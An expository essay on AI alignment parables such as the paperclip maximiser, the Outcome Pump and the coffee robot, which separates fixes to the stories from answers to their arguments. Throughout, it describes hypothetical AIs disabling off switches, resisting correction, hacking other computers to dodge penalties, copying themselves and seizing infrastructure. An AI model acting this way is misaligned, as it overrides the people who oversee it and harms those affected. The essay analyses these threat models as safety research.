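# Fixes to the literal story of AI alignment parables, and the arguments behind the stories

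## What are the alignment parables, and what does it mean to fix the story?

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what the people who build and use them want. Writers in the field have often explained their worries through alignment parables, short fictional stories that each convey an argument about why a powerful AI might not do what people want. They invented some of these stories and took others from myth and poetry.

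Readers tend to respond to a parable by suggesting a fix to the story. They say the paperclip machine should have stopped at a million, the apprentice should have written down the magic word, and somebody should have put the robot's off switch out of its reach. Some of these fixes answer the argument the story conveys, but many don't, and it can be hard to tell which do while still thinking in terms of the story.

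### The stories

The best-known parable is about a paperclip maker, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It raises its own intelligence so that it can make more. In *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, the AI may end up turning the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. People die as a side effect because it has used up what they need to live.

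The wish-granting device comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. His "Outcome Pump" is a mindless machine that resets time repeatedly until a chosen outcome happens. Its owner uses a wheelchair and cannot rescue his mother from a burning building, so he sets the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air.

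In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), an apprentice whose master is away orders a broom to fetch water for a bath, then cannot remember the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves carry water, and the flood ends only when the sorcerer comes home. Many people know the story from Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), where Mickey Mouse has the broom fill a cauldron.

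The story of King Midas is much older. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers Midas any reward he chooses, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. His bread, meat and wine turn to gold too, and he goes hungry and thirsty until he begs Bacchus to undo the gift. Ovid doesn't include the daughter whom Midas turns to gold, but she appears in the version that the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*.

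Russell also came up with the story of the robot sent for coffee. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he argued that a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might get in its way. His one-line version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and Conitzer (2026) still used it to introduce the problem a decade later in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*.

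### The terms

In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. Its *final goal* is what it pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses tax returns as an example of a means. Most people file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about. For the paperclip maker, paperclips are the final goal and intelligence is a means to making them.

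*Expected utility* is a way of scoring a plan whose result is uncertain. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the probability that the plan will lead to that outcome, and adds up the products:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

*AI Alignment*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a robot that has to fill a cauldron. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Suppose that a careful plan fills the cauldron with probability 0.9, and that a reckless plan, which also floods the workshop, fills it with probability 0.99. The utility function has no term for floods, so the plans' expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.99. A *maximiser*, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility, therefore floods the workshop.

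This picture of an agent is much older than AI. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces it from the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed averaging the values of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the twentieth century. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out consistency conditions for preferences (for instance, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C) and showed that one can treat any agent that meets them as a maximiser of expected utility. AI research then adopted what Russell calls the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it. The machines in the parables fit this model and have a great deal of power.

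The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell illustrates this in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* with a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver will not make it start refusing to go to addresses that are divisible by 17. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could still lack the other qualities that make up wisdom. He allows some exceptions, since a system with very little intelligence might be unable to have complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and it does not imply that they are all equally easy to build or that a bad one is likely.

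*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The coffee robot shows how the first of these arises. Its utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. If there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong, its expected utility is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. Survival has no value of its own in this calculation, and the result would be the same if the goal were to compute a thousand more digits of pi. Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals and situations, but not all of them. He grants, for example, that an agent without efficient technology, or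 one with rivals as strong as itself, may find that gathering more resources is not worth the effort.

*Outer alignment* concerns whether the goal or reward that the designers specify captures what they want. It fails in the Outcome Pump story because the owner wants his mother alive and well but specifies her distance from a point. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described the general mechanism. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be terrible. Russell saw the same pattern in the stories of Midas, the apprentice and the genie of the lamp.

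*Inner alignment* concerns whether a trained system pursues the goal it was trained on. For example, developers might reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, when the exit in every training maze happens to be green. A program that had learnt to seek green things would get full marks in training but go wrong in the first maze with a red exit, even though the developers had rewarded exactly what they wanted. The same parable can illustrate either an inner or an outer alignment failure. According to LessWrong, many readers thought the paperclip maker's developers had asked it for paperclips, which is an outer failure, but Yudkowsky has since said that the intended lesson was about inner failure.

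### Story-level and premise-level fixes

The difference between changing a story and answering its argument is easiest to see in an example from outside AI, the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one person instead. One argument philosophers base on this case is that the bystander ought to pull the lever because five deaths are worse than one and nothing else about the choice matters morally.

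Someone might reply that the five could walk round the trolley. That changes the scene, but a philosopher can put the track in a narrow tunnel and leave every step of the argument as strong or as weak as before. Someone else might reply that killing and letting die differ morally. Pulling the lever kills one person, whereas leaving it alone lets five die, so something besides the number of deaths may matter. This reply denies the argument's second step, and it would apply equally if the trolley became a flood or a shortage of medicine. It may be mistaken (philosophers have argued about it for decades), but a defender of the conclusion has to answer it.

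The argument behind the paperclip maker has steps too. An essay on the website of the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reconstructs it from Bostrom's later work roughly like this:

1. The first superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human, could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence.
2. High intelligence has no necessary connection with benevolence (the orthogonality thesis).
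3. Whatever its final goal, such a machine would have reason to pursue certain means that are bad for people, above all acquiring resources without limit (instrumental convergence).
4. Human bodies are resources, and human lives depend on others, that the machine could use.
5. So the first superintelligent machine could threaten human existence.

There are no paperclips in the list. That is why so many repairs to the story miss it.

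A *story-level fix* is a proposal that changes a detail of the parable but leaves every premise of its argument intact. The usual example is "Make only a million paperclips," which replaces one final goal with another. The argument's third step is about final goals in general, so it applies to the new goal too unless somebody can show otherwise. Bostrom maintains that even the goal of making 32 paperclips could lead to unlimited acquisition of resources, since the machine could always use more of them to check its work.

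A *premise-level fix* makes a premise of the argument false, or shows that the conclusion does not follow. Someone who expects many AI systems of similar strength to hold one another in check rejects the first premise, while someone who thinks that real understanding brings good motives with it rejects the second. Others may accept all four premises but object to what people draw from them, because the argument so far supports only "could threaten", which is a much weaker claim than "will probably destroy".

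Engineers can also try to make a premise false by building a machine to which it does not apply. In the coffee robot story, mounting the off switch high on a wall is only a story-level fix, because the robot still does better if nobody presses the switch and so has a reason to keep people away from the wall. In Scientific American, Russell proposes building a robot whose purpose is to serve human values but which is unsure what those values are. If a person reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that it was about to do something wrong, so being switched off serves its purpose. This design removes the source of the incentive to disable the switch, which was a fixed objective that the robot took for granted, though whether it works outside a simple model is a separate question.

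The wording of a proposal does not settle which kind it is. A cap on production would count as premise-level if its proposer could show that a machine with a capped goal has no reason to go on acquiring resources. The classification also depends on which argument the parable is meant to illustrate. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his story, complaining that people were citing it as a claim about what superintelligent machines could not understand. He wrote that he had meant it as a point about how complex human values are, and so about how much a machine's goals would have to include. Forbidding the Outcome Pump to blow up buildings does not address that point, because its target is still the mother's distance from the centre and still omits the owner's other wishes.

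Story-level fixes can still be useful. A city should fence its tram lines to save lives, whatever its philosophers conclude about the trolley problem, and a production limit, a spending limit or an off switch can likewise be a good engineering precaution. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls the ability to turn a system off one of the primary tools for reducing the risk from a misbehaving AI, then examines a separate question, whether the system would have an incentive to stop anyone from using it. The switch may be all the protection needed against a machine that cannot tamper with it or influence the people nearby. The parables concern machines that can do both. A switch may still be worth having for those machines, but it leaves the argument unanswered. An argument can also be answered before a practical fix exists. A theorist might describe a kind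 of goal that gives a machine no reason to gather resources, and so refute the third step for machines with that goal, years before anyone knows how to train a machine to have it.

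## What were the parables meant to show, and how did they come to be read literally?

Writers have used the same parables to support different arguments, so a fix that answers one version may not answer another. In the oldest versions about computers, a machine carries out an order too literally. Nobody gives an order in the earliest paperclip texts, and one first appeared in the story about ten years later.

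### Wiener's tales of magic

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the idea that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, so they can step in and change its course whenever they like. His counterexample was IBM's checkers program, which used the record of past games to work out how much weight to give each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was clearly better than the man who had programmed it.

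Wiener worried most about speed. A machine may finish a job long before anyone understands its method, and then criticism comes too late to help. Wiener remarked that if the sorcerer's apprentice had needed to look up the stopping spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. His next example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Unlike the coffee robot, the factory wouldn't stop its owner from switching it off, but he learns too late that he should.

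Wiener then turned to stories in which magic grants exactly what was asked. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation money from the factory whose machinery has killed his son. Wiener expected similar results wherever people start a fast, irrevocable process after conveying only part of what they want. He wrote that they had better be sure they have given the machine the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He feared the same about a computer that learnt military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could choose a strategy that won on points but led to the loss of the country.

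The literal reading is therefore correct for Wiener's stories, in which someone gives the machine the wrong purpose and the machine carries it out. Wiener had a second worry too, which he explained through slavery rather than magic. Masters want slaves who are both intelligent and subservient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Pessimists Archive's version of the sentence includes a jab that other versions omit, "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel's reply addresses the worry about clever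 slaves, but it does little to answer the bottle factory story, in which a factory that also has no will ruins its owner by following his instructions.

Two decades later, Samuel had not changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later views an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified", because computers had done so much good. That record is evidence against predictions of disaster from ordinary automation. But Wiener was warning about machines that people cannot interfere with once started, and most computers of 1981 were not like that.

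Journalists treated the two worries as one. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page in which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains will not take over the world. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, opens with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as tales of man-made devices that overwhelm people. But the broom follows its instructions while the monster turns on its maker, so a remedy for one may be useless against the other.

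### The first paperclips

The earliest known mention of a paperclip-making AI is in a message that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, on 11 March 2003. He expected a class of hostile AIs to have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that such a goal seems stupid to people only because they judge it with their full moral make-up. He did not mention an owner or a factory, or explain how the AI got its goal.

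Bostrom presented his version at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses paperclips twice. The first use illustrates that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence's top goal could be to serve humanity, or it could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, in which case the superintelligence would resist any attempt to change the goal. The second use illustrates how a project could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers builds a superintelligence but makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

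In Bostrom's paperclip example, the programmers' mistake could be a badly written objective or a slip that leaves the machine with a goal nobody wrote down. He did not write that anybody had asked for paperclips. A little later he did use the language of fairy tales, warning that people need to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence "because we might get it". That warning follows a different example, a world that people would now call desirable but that turns out to have lost things essential to human flourishing.

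He also treated bad wording as one of the more manageable problems. People could reduce this risk by asking the superintelligence to work out what a request was meant to achieve. They could not put off choosing its top goal in the same way, and he thought the whole future might depend on that choice.

Two of Yudkowsky's messages from the following months also fit badly with a story about orders. Yudkowsky (2003), in *HUMOR: Friendly AI Critical Failure Table*, listed 28 outcomes for role-players whose project to build a benevolent AI fails. Players roll three ten-sided dice to choose one. An AI that treats every spoken request as a wish and grants it literally results from rolling three ones, a one-in-a-thousand chance. In another entry, the AI carefully follows both the spirit and the letter of whatever the United Nations General Assembly votes for. The table is a joke, but Yudkowsky plainly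 did not consider literal obedience the main way to fail.

In the other message, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) replied to what may be the first attempt to repair the paperclip story. Keith Henson, writing to the same mailing list in February 2004, had suggested that the machine might start to think about what paperclips are for. It could then switch to plastic, branch out into report covers, and finally give up on paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter "from the perspective of a mind that only wants paperclips". Henson had imagined a machine that makes paperclips as a means of keeping documents together, whereas in Yudkowsky's version the paperclips are the final goal and their usefulness to an office is irrelevant.

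By 2012 Bostrom was listing paperclips alongside two other goals, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. He thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with humanlike values. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added an instruction to the story. An AI that runs production in a factory is given the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible (or, in a variant, exactly a million). That book therefore supports reading the parable as a story about a factory owner's careless instruction.

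### Paperclips or squiggles?

Yudkowsky has objected to this reading more than once. In December 2018 he wrote on Twitter that his original idea was a complete failure of alignment, which leaves a superintelligence with a goal that looks random to people. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal happens to be making tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. On 27 October 2022 he said that he had intended a lesson about a goal nobody asked for, and that the popular lesson about an order obeyed too well was false.

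LessWrong's editors then rewrote their reference entry and renamed it "Squiggle Maximizer". The revision history shows the old and new wording side by side. The editors replaced paperclips with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" and added a historical note that gives inner alignment as the intended lesson. They also changed the credit for the idea twice, first from Bostrom to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message alone.

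The new name was in place by 5 April 2023, the date of the last edit that LessWrong records. The entry's discussion page suggests it was in place slightly earlier, because a complaint about the new name appears there before a notice about a post from 14 March. The editors therefore probably changed the name in the five months after Yudkowsky's October statement.

The complaint, preserved on LessWrong, was that the editors had given one name to two ideas. The objector wrote that paperclip maximising, as people usually understand it, is not an example of squiggle maximising, and that their shared origin is "just etymology". A second reader agreed and thought the paperclips were a good story for newcomers. This reader also asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles were more likely than paperclips or any other outcome.

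The wording of Yudkowsky's 2003 message gives the objectors some support. The message contains no order, so he is right that the popular version is not what he wrote, but it also contains nothing about training or molecules. Alignment researchers did not introduce the distinction between inner and outer alignment until 2019. The message does support the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky believes that he wrote an earlier and fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but none has turned up. He may well remember correctly what he had in mind, but the surviving text is not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

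Even after the renaming, LessWrong gives orthogonality and instrumental convergence as the ideas that the story was created to illustrate, and neither concerns where a goal comes from. The same is true of the formal definition in Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*, an undated encyclopedia entry. If tᵢ is the number of seconds for which paperclip *i* exists, counted over the lifetime of the universe, the machine's utility is proportional to

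U = Σ tᵢ

and the machine takes whichever action it expects to make this sum largest. An owner could have ordered that goal, a programmer could have typed it by mistake, or it could have emerged from training. The machine would behave in the same way once it had it.

### How the order spread

The story reached the general press in the 2010s. In August 2014, LessWrong users were sharing a *Guardian* article that mentioned it, and in June 2016 they were sharing a piece in *The Economist*. Popular explainers often changed the product but kept the instruction. In Tim Urban's introduction to AI on Wait But Why (2015), a company tells a handwriting machine to produce as many practice notes as it can. The AI-safety educator Rob Miles told a similar story on video about a machine that collects stamps. In the browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), players play as the AI and begin by making clips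 for sale.

Reference works and technical readers then passed on the version in which the AI is ordered to make paperclips. In 2022, Wikipedia's article *Instrumental convergence* credited Bostrom's 2003 paper with a scenario about an AI "tasked with manufacturing paperclips", although the paper describes no such task. Wheeler (2023), in *Human extinction from alignment problems*, a comment on a Linux news site, takes the moral to be a familiar complaint about software, that computers do what people tell them to do, not what people meant. The computer scientist Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, describes the story as a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence".

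The story is easier to tell if someone orders the machine to make paperclips, because the order explains why it makes them, and anyone who knows about Midas can guess the rest. In the mid-2010s, many people who wrote about AI safety on LessWrong, not just newcomers, also expected developers to build a powerful AI by giving it a goal, which it would follow exactly, including any flaws. That is Russell's standard model, and a literal paperclip order fairly illustrates one of its dangers. Readers go wrong when they conclude that a more careful order would remove every danger in the argument.

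### The machine as a company

Some writers took the paperclip maker as satire. The science-fiction author Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News that a machine which pursues one goal and ignores the damage behaves just like a technology company. He was criticizing Elon Musk's variant of the story, in which an AI built to pick strawberries covers the world with strawberry fields. The novelist Charles Stross described corporations in a talk that year as old and very slow AIs. In "Is AI the Paperclip?", the essayist Nicholas Carr described AI itself as the product that an industry cannot stop making.

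Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence had already excluded corporations, because they are not integrated enough to be single intellects and are worse than individual people at many things. His example of such a limit was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A company acts through employees who can refuse and under laws that a government can change, so regulation may be enough to restrain it. The satire makes a fair point about how decent people can together serve a goal that few of them would choose, but it doesn't show whether a machine that needs no employees would be safe.

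### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky himself once set out the argument as a numbered list. In an exchange that Caplan (2016) published, he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of its statements he denied. The first was the orthogonality thesis and the second was instrumental convergence. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge. A list in plainer words makes it easier to see what a critic is rejecting:

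1. A machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any final goal.
2. The final goal of a very capable machine will probably differ from what people want, because its designers specify the wrong goal or because it acquires another one in training.
3. For most final goals, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown or correction are useful means.
4. The machine will be able to secure those means even if people try to stop it.
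5. A world that serves the machine's goal as fully as possible will contain little that people value, and perhaps no people.

If all five are true, building such a machine will probably end in disaster. The numbering differs from that in the IEET's reconstruction, which had no counterpart to Premise 2. Premise 4 could hold even without a machine that rapidly improves its own intelligence. According to LessWrong's entry, a less impressive AI could take control of a sufficiently automated society with some fairly narrow trick.

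Few of the tellings need the whole list.

| Telling | Where the goal comes from | Premises its lesson needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's bottle factory | The owner's program | 2, and a weak form of 4 (the owner could stop it but learns too late) |
| The Outcome Pump | The user's request | 2 and 5 |
| The coffee robot | The owner's order | 3 and 4 |
| Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 | Not stated | 1 |
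| Bostrom's "completely arbitrary" goal, 2003 | Not stated | 1, and the part of 3 about resisting correction |
| Bostrom's programmers, 2003 | An unspecified design mistake | All five |
| The factory AI in *Superintelligence*, 2014 | An assigned goal | All five |
| The squiggle maximiser | Training that goes astray | All five |
| The paperclip maker as a company | Owners and markets | 2 and 3 |

The factory AI and the squiggle maximiser differ only in how Premise 2 comes true. Better instructions might have saved the people near the factory, but they would not help with the squiggle maximiser, because in that story the developers' instructions may have been good already.

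### The first repairs

People began proposing "why not just…" fixes soon after the paperclip story appeared. In 2004, Henson expected that a machine that thought hard enough about paperclips would move on to something more sensible, which amounted to doubting Premise 1. To answer the argument, he would have had to show why intelligence should change a final goal and not just the means to it.

A dispute from 2006 concerned Premise 2. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness, from faces and voices for example, and that designers make this happiness the machines' basic value. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In an exchange that Hibbard sent to several mailing lists (*Re: Two draft papers*, 2006), Yudkowsky defended the example as a problem for supervised and reinforcement learning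 in general, the methods Hibbard's proposal relied on. He complained that one could always appeal to a different algorithm that "in some unspecified way, doesn't have a problem". Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard each had a fair complaint about the other. A story in which one design fails does not refute every design of that kind, so Yudkowsky needed an argument that covered them all. But Hibbard could not defend the proposal by pointing to better versions without describing what would make them better.

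Other readers tried to limit what the machine could do rather than change its goal. In 2011 LessWrong users were discussing failsafe rules, and elsewhere people suggested unplugging the machine or building a second AI that was sympathetic to human needs. These proposals are mostly about Premise 4. Whether unplugging works depends partly on Premise 3, as with the coffee robot's off switch. The second AI might well be strong enough to restrain the first, but its builders would have to give it the right goal, and under Premise 2 they would probably fail.

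## Would a cap on production stop the paperclip maker?

The most common repair to the paperclip story is to cap production. The machine's owner asks for exactly one million paperclips and expects it to stop when it has made them. A machine with this goal has no reason to make more, so it won't turn the Earth into paperclips. But it may still use the Earth for other purposes, and in *Superintelligence* Bostrom argued that it would.

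### Exactly one million

Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if exactly a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It runs the production line, counts a million clips, and estimates a 0.999999 probability that the count is right. If it stops there, its expected utility is 0.999999. Suppose also that a recount has no downside and has an even chance of revealing any mistake in time to correct it. Recounting then halves the chance of ending up with the wrong number, which raises the expected utility to 0.9999995.

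The difference is half a millionth, and no factory owner would care about it. But a maximiser picks the higher number however small the gap, so it counts again, and then it faces the same choice. After *n* recounts its expected utility is

EU(n) = 1 − 0.000001 / 2ⁿ

which rises with every recount and never reaches 1. Twenty recounts cut the doubt to about one in a trillion, and a twenty-first still beats stopping.

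Counting paperclips takes little equipment, but after twenty recounts, any remaining mistake is probably one that recounting cannot reveal, such as a faulty camera. Bostrom's examples are that the machine might have hallucinated the paperclips or might have false memories. To test for these, the machine would need other instruments and more computing power to work through more unusual ways it could be wrong, and more of both would always help a little. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for an online group that was reading Bostrom's book, tells the story with only ten paperclips and gives his name for the result, "infrastructure profusion". The world's resources go into equipment instead of paperclips, and people are no better off.

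Asking for "at least a million" makes matters slightly worse, because making spare clips is an easy way to guard against a miscount. Rounding in a real computer could stop the recounts, but only by accident. In standard double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, the expected utility would round to exactly 1 after about 35 recounts, and the machine would then calculate no gain from another. A program that stored the probability of failure instead of the probability of success could keep distinguishing between the options for about a thousand recounts.

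The calculation assumes that recounting costs the machine nothing. Bostrom made this condition explicit in 2012, when he specified that the extra resources had no relevant cost to the agent. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that a machine's costs are low has assumed something about its desires. The electricity used for recounting is a cost to the factory's owner. It is a cost to the machine only if the machine's utility depends on it, and the utility function above has no term for electricity.

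### A price on effort

So the owner might add one. Suppose each recount takes a small amount *c* off the machine's utility. The *n*th recount is then worth making only if

0.000001 / 2ⁿ > c

Suppose the penalty for each recount, *c*, is one ten-millionth. The first three recounts gain 5, 2.5 and 1.25 ten-millionths, so each is worth more than the penalty. The fourth would gain only 0.625 ten-millionths, so the machine stops. Any penalty above zero eventually stops the recounting, because the gains keep shrinking while the penalty stays fixed. For the narrow problem of endless checking, this is a premise-level fix, since it removes the machine's reason to continue.

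The penalty has to be small enough for the machine to do its job. If making one clip carries the same penalty as one recount, the penalty for a million clips is 0.1, and a successful run is still worth 0.9. If the penalty were ten times larger, the total would be 1, which is all the machine could gain, so it would have no reason to start.

Deciding what counts as effort is harder. Suppose the designers penalize the machine for the electricity recorded on the factory's meter. A recount on the factory's own computers uses ten units, while a recount on computers the machine has broken into elsewhere uses one unit at the factory and many more at the other site. The machine prefers the break-in because the meter records less electricity. Russell's point about variables missing from an objective applies to the penalty as much as to the goal it is supposed to restrain. In the discussion under *Superintelligence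 12*, readers proposed limits on energy, processing cycles and the area that the machine may touch. The reader who proposed the energy limit noticed the gap, and wrote that the total would "(somehow)" have to include all activity under the machine's control.

A penalty on the machine's energy use is difficult to define when the machine can hire people, write programs and build other machines. If the penalty leaves out energy used by helpers, building a helper is the plan with the smallest penalty. Energy is also a poor measure of damage, since one forged message might do more harm than a year of recounting paperclips. A penalty that tracked damage properly would need to cover most of what people mind losing, and according to Premise 2, designers will probably fail to write that down.

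Once the clips are finished, a crude penalty on large-scale activity may still be enough to stop the machine from filling a planet with computers, because it has at most a millionth of a unit to gain. The penalty does much less while the machine is still making clips. If, as in the coffee robot's case, there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch the machine off before it finishes, disabling the switch is worth 0.1 units, a million times the penalty for a recount. A penalty just large enough to stop the checking would hardly affect the decision about the switch.

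### Good enough

Another fix is to build a *satisficer*, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold instead of searching for the best one. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is 9. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten clips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it has no reason to make more or to recount the ones it has.

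Armstrong then argues that this machine may be as dangerous as a maximiser. If it can modify itself, or build other machines, one of its options is to create a maximiser with the same utility function. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes settles for less. So, leaving aside cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser,

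E(U if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U if a satisficer of U exists)

A maximiser could also use any plan that would get the satisficer past its threshold, and it will carry out that plan or a better one. The satisficer can therefore also pass its threshold by creating a maximiser. If the original plan is complicated and self-modification is simple, Armstrong expects the satisficer to modify itself.

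Several readers objected to this last step. They argued that if becoming a maximiser and staying a satisficer both meet the threshold, the satisficer has no preference between them. It would favour the simpler route only if effort lowered its utility or its search reached simple plans first. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not meet the threshold, and a commenter gave an example where it doesn't.

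Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because nine is enough for her. Before the toss, her expected utility is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would refuse the nine and take the ten, for an expected utility of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can reach her threshold only by turning herself into a maximiser.

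The commenter called the example contrived, and it works only if Sally chooses one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole plan before the toss, she would commit to refusing the nine and would not need to rewrite herself. Still, the example shows that a satisficer can have a positive reason to become a maximiser when its current way of choosing leaves it below its threshold. When it is already above the threshold, Armstrong's argument shows only that its goal does not rule out the change.

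The machine with a threshold of 9 might make ten clips and stop, or it might build a maximiser that covers the Earth in factories. Either would satisfy its goal equally well. One of Armstrong's readers remarked that a satisficer isn't fully defined until someone specifies how it chooses among options that pass. Designers could tell it to pick the least disruptive one, but they would then have to measure disruption, which raises the same problem as penalising effort. Another reader worried about a satisficer that builds an assistant to gather resources. The assistant might keep gathering them after the satisficer has met its goal.

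The position of the cap in the formula also matters. Armstrong's machine compares the expected number of clips with 9, so it would accept a plan that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ clips and otherwise produces none, because the expected number is 10. A commenter suggested ignoring every clip after the ninth before calculating the expected number, which makes this gamble almost worthless. But a machine that maximises this capped expected number would again count its nine clips for ever.

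### A deadline

Gallow describes a superintelligent agent called Sia with a modest goal. Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for Sia to use the usual means of improving its own intelligence or hoarding resources, because stopping to do either would delay the milk. Gallow gives this example on the way to a more general result about instrumental reasons.

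One critic has replied that the example covers only the trip to the store. Suppose Sia has put the milk on the doorstep but sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is the wrong carton. A late delivery would be better than none, so checking has some value, and if Sia has no reason to save effort, it will keep checking forever. To prevent this, the critic proposes limiting the goal in time as well as in scale, for example by asking for a quart of milk within the next ten minutes or a million paperclips today.

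By the eleventh minute, the milk has either arrived in time or it hasn't, and nothing Sia does can change that. Every action has the same expected utility, so checking is no better than any other action. This is because the goal depends on the milk, not on Sia's confidence. If the designers had asked Sia to be as sure as possible that the milk had arrived in time, Sia would keep checking.

A deadline alone doesn't strictly end the checking. Sia might give a one-in-a-billion chance to its clock being fast, in which case the deadline has not passed and further effort could still help. If effort carries no penalty, even that chance is reason enough to keep checking. The doubt shrinks as the hours pass, but it does not vanish. Adding even a tiny penalty for effort would end the checking.

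The first ten minutes are more of a problem. Suppose Sia has a 99% chance of getting through the traffic in time, and seizing control of the city's traffic lights would raise this to 99.9%. That gain of 0.009 is thousands of times the value of a recount, so Sia seizes the lights. The deadline only rules out actions that Sia doesn't have time for. This is a strong limit on a delivery robot that can only drive, but a much weaker one on a machine that can break into computers in seconds, and "a million paperclips today" gives such a machine a whole day.

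Sia also has no reason to clean up after itself. If it copied itself onto a thousand other computers to plan the route, it would gain nothing by deleting the copies in the eleventh minute. Copies that share its expired goal may do nothing further, but any helper that Sia built with an open-ended goal would keep working.

The critic extends the claim to goals that repeat, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. A machine that seized the Earth to recount this year's clips might provoke human resistance or some unforeseen disaster, and so lose next year's production. This is a persuasive answer about recounting, because the chance of such a loss may be small but is larger than the chance that a count is still wrong after thousands of recounts.

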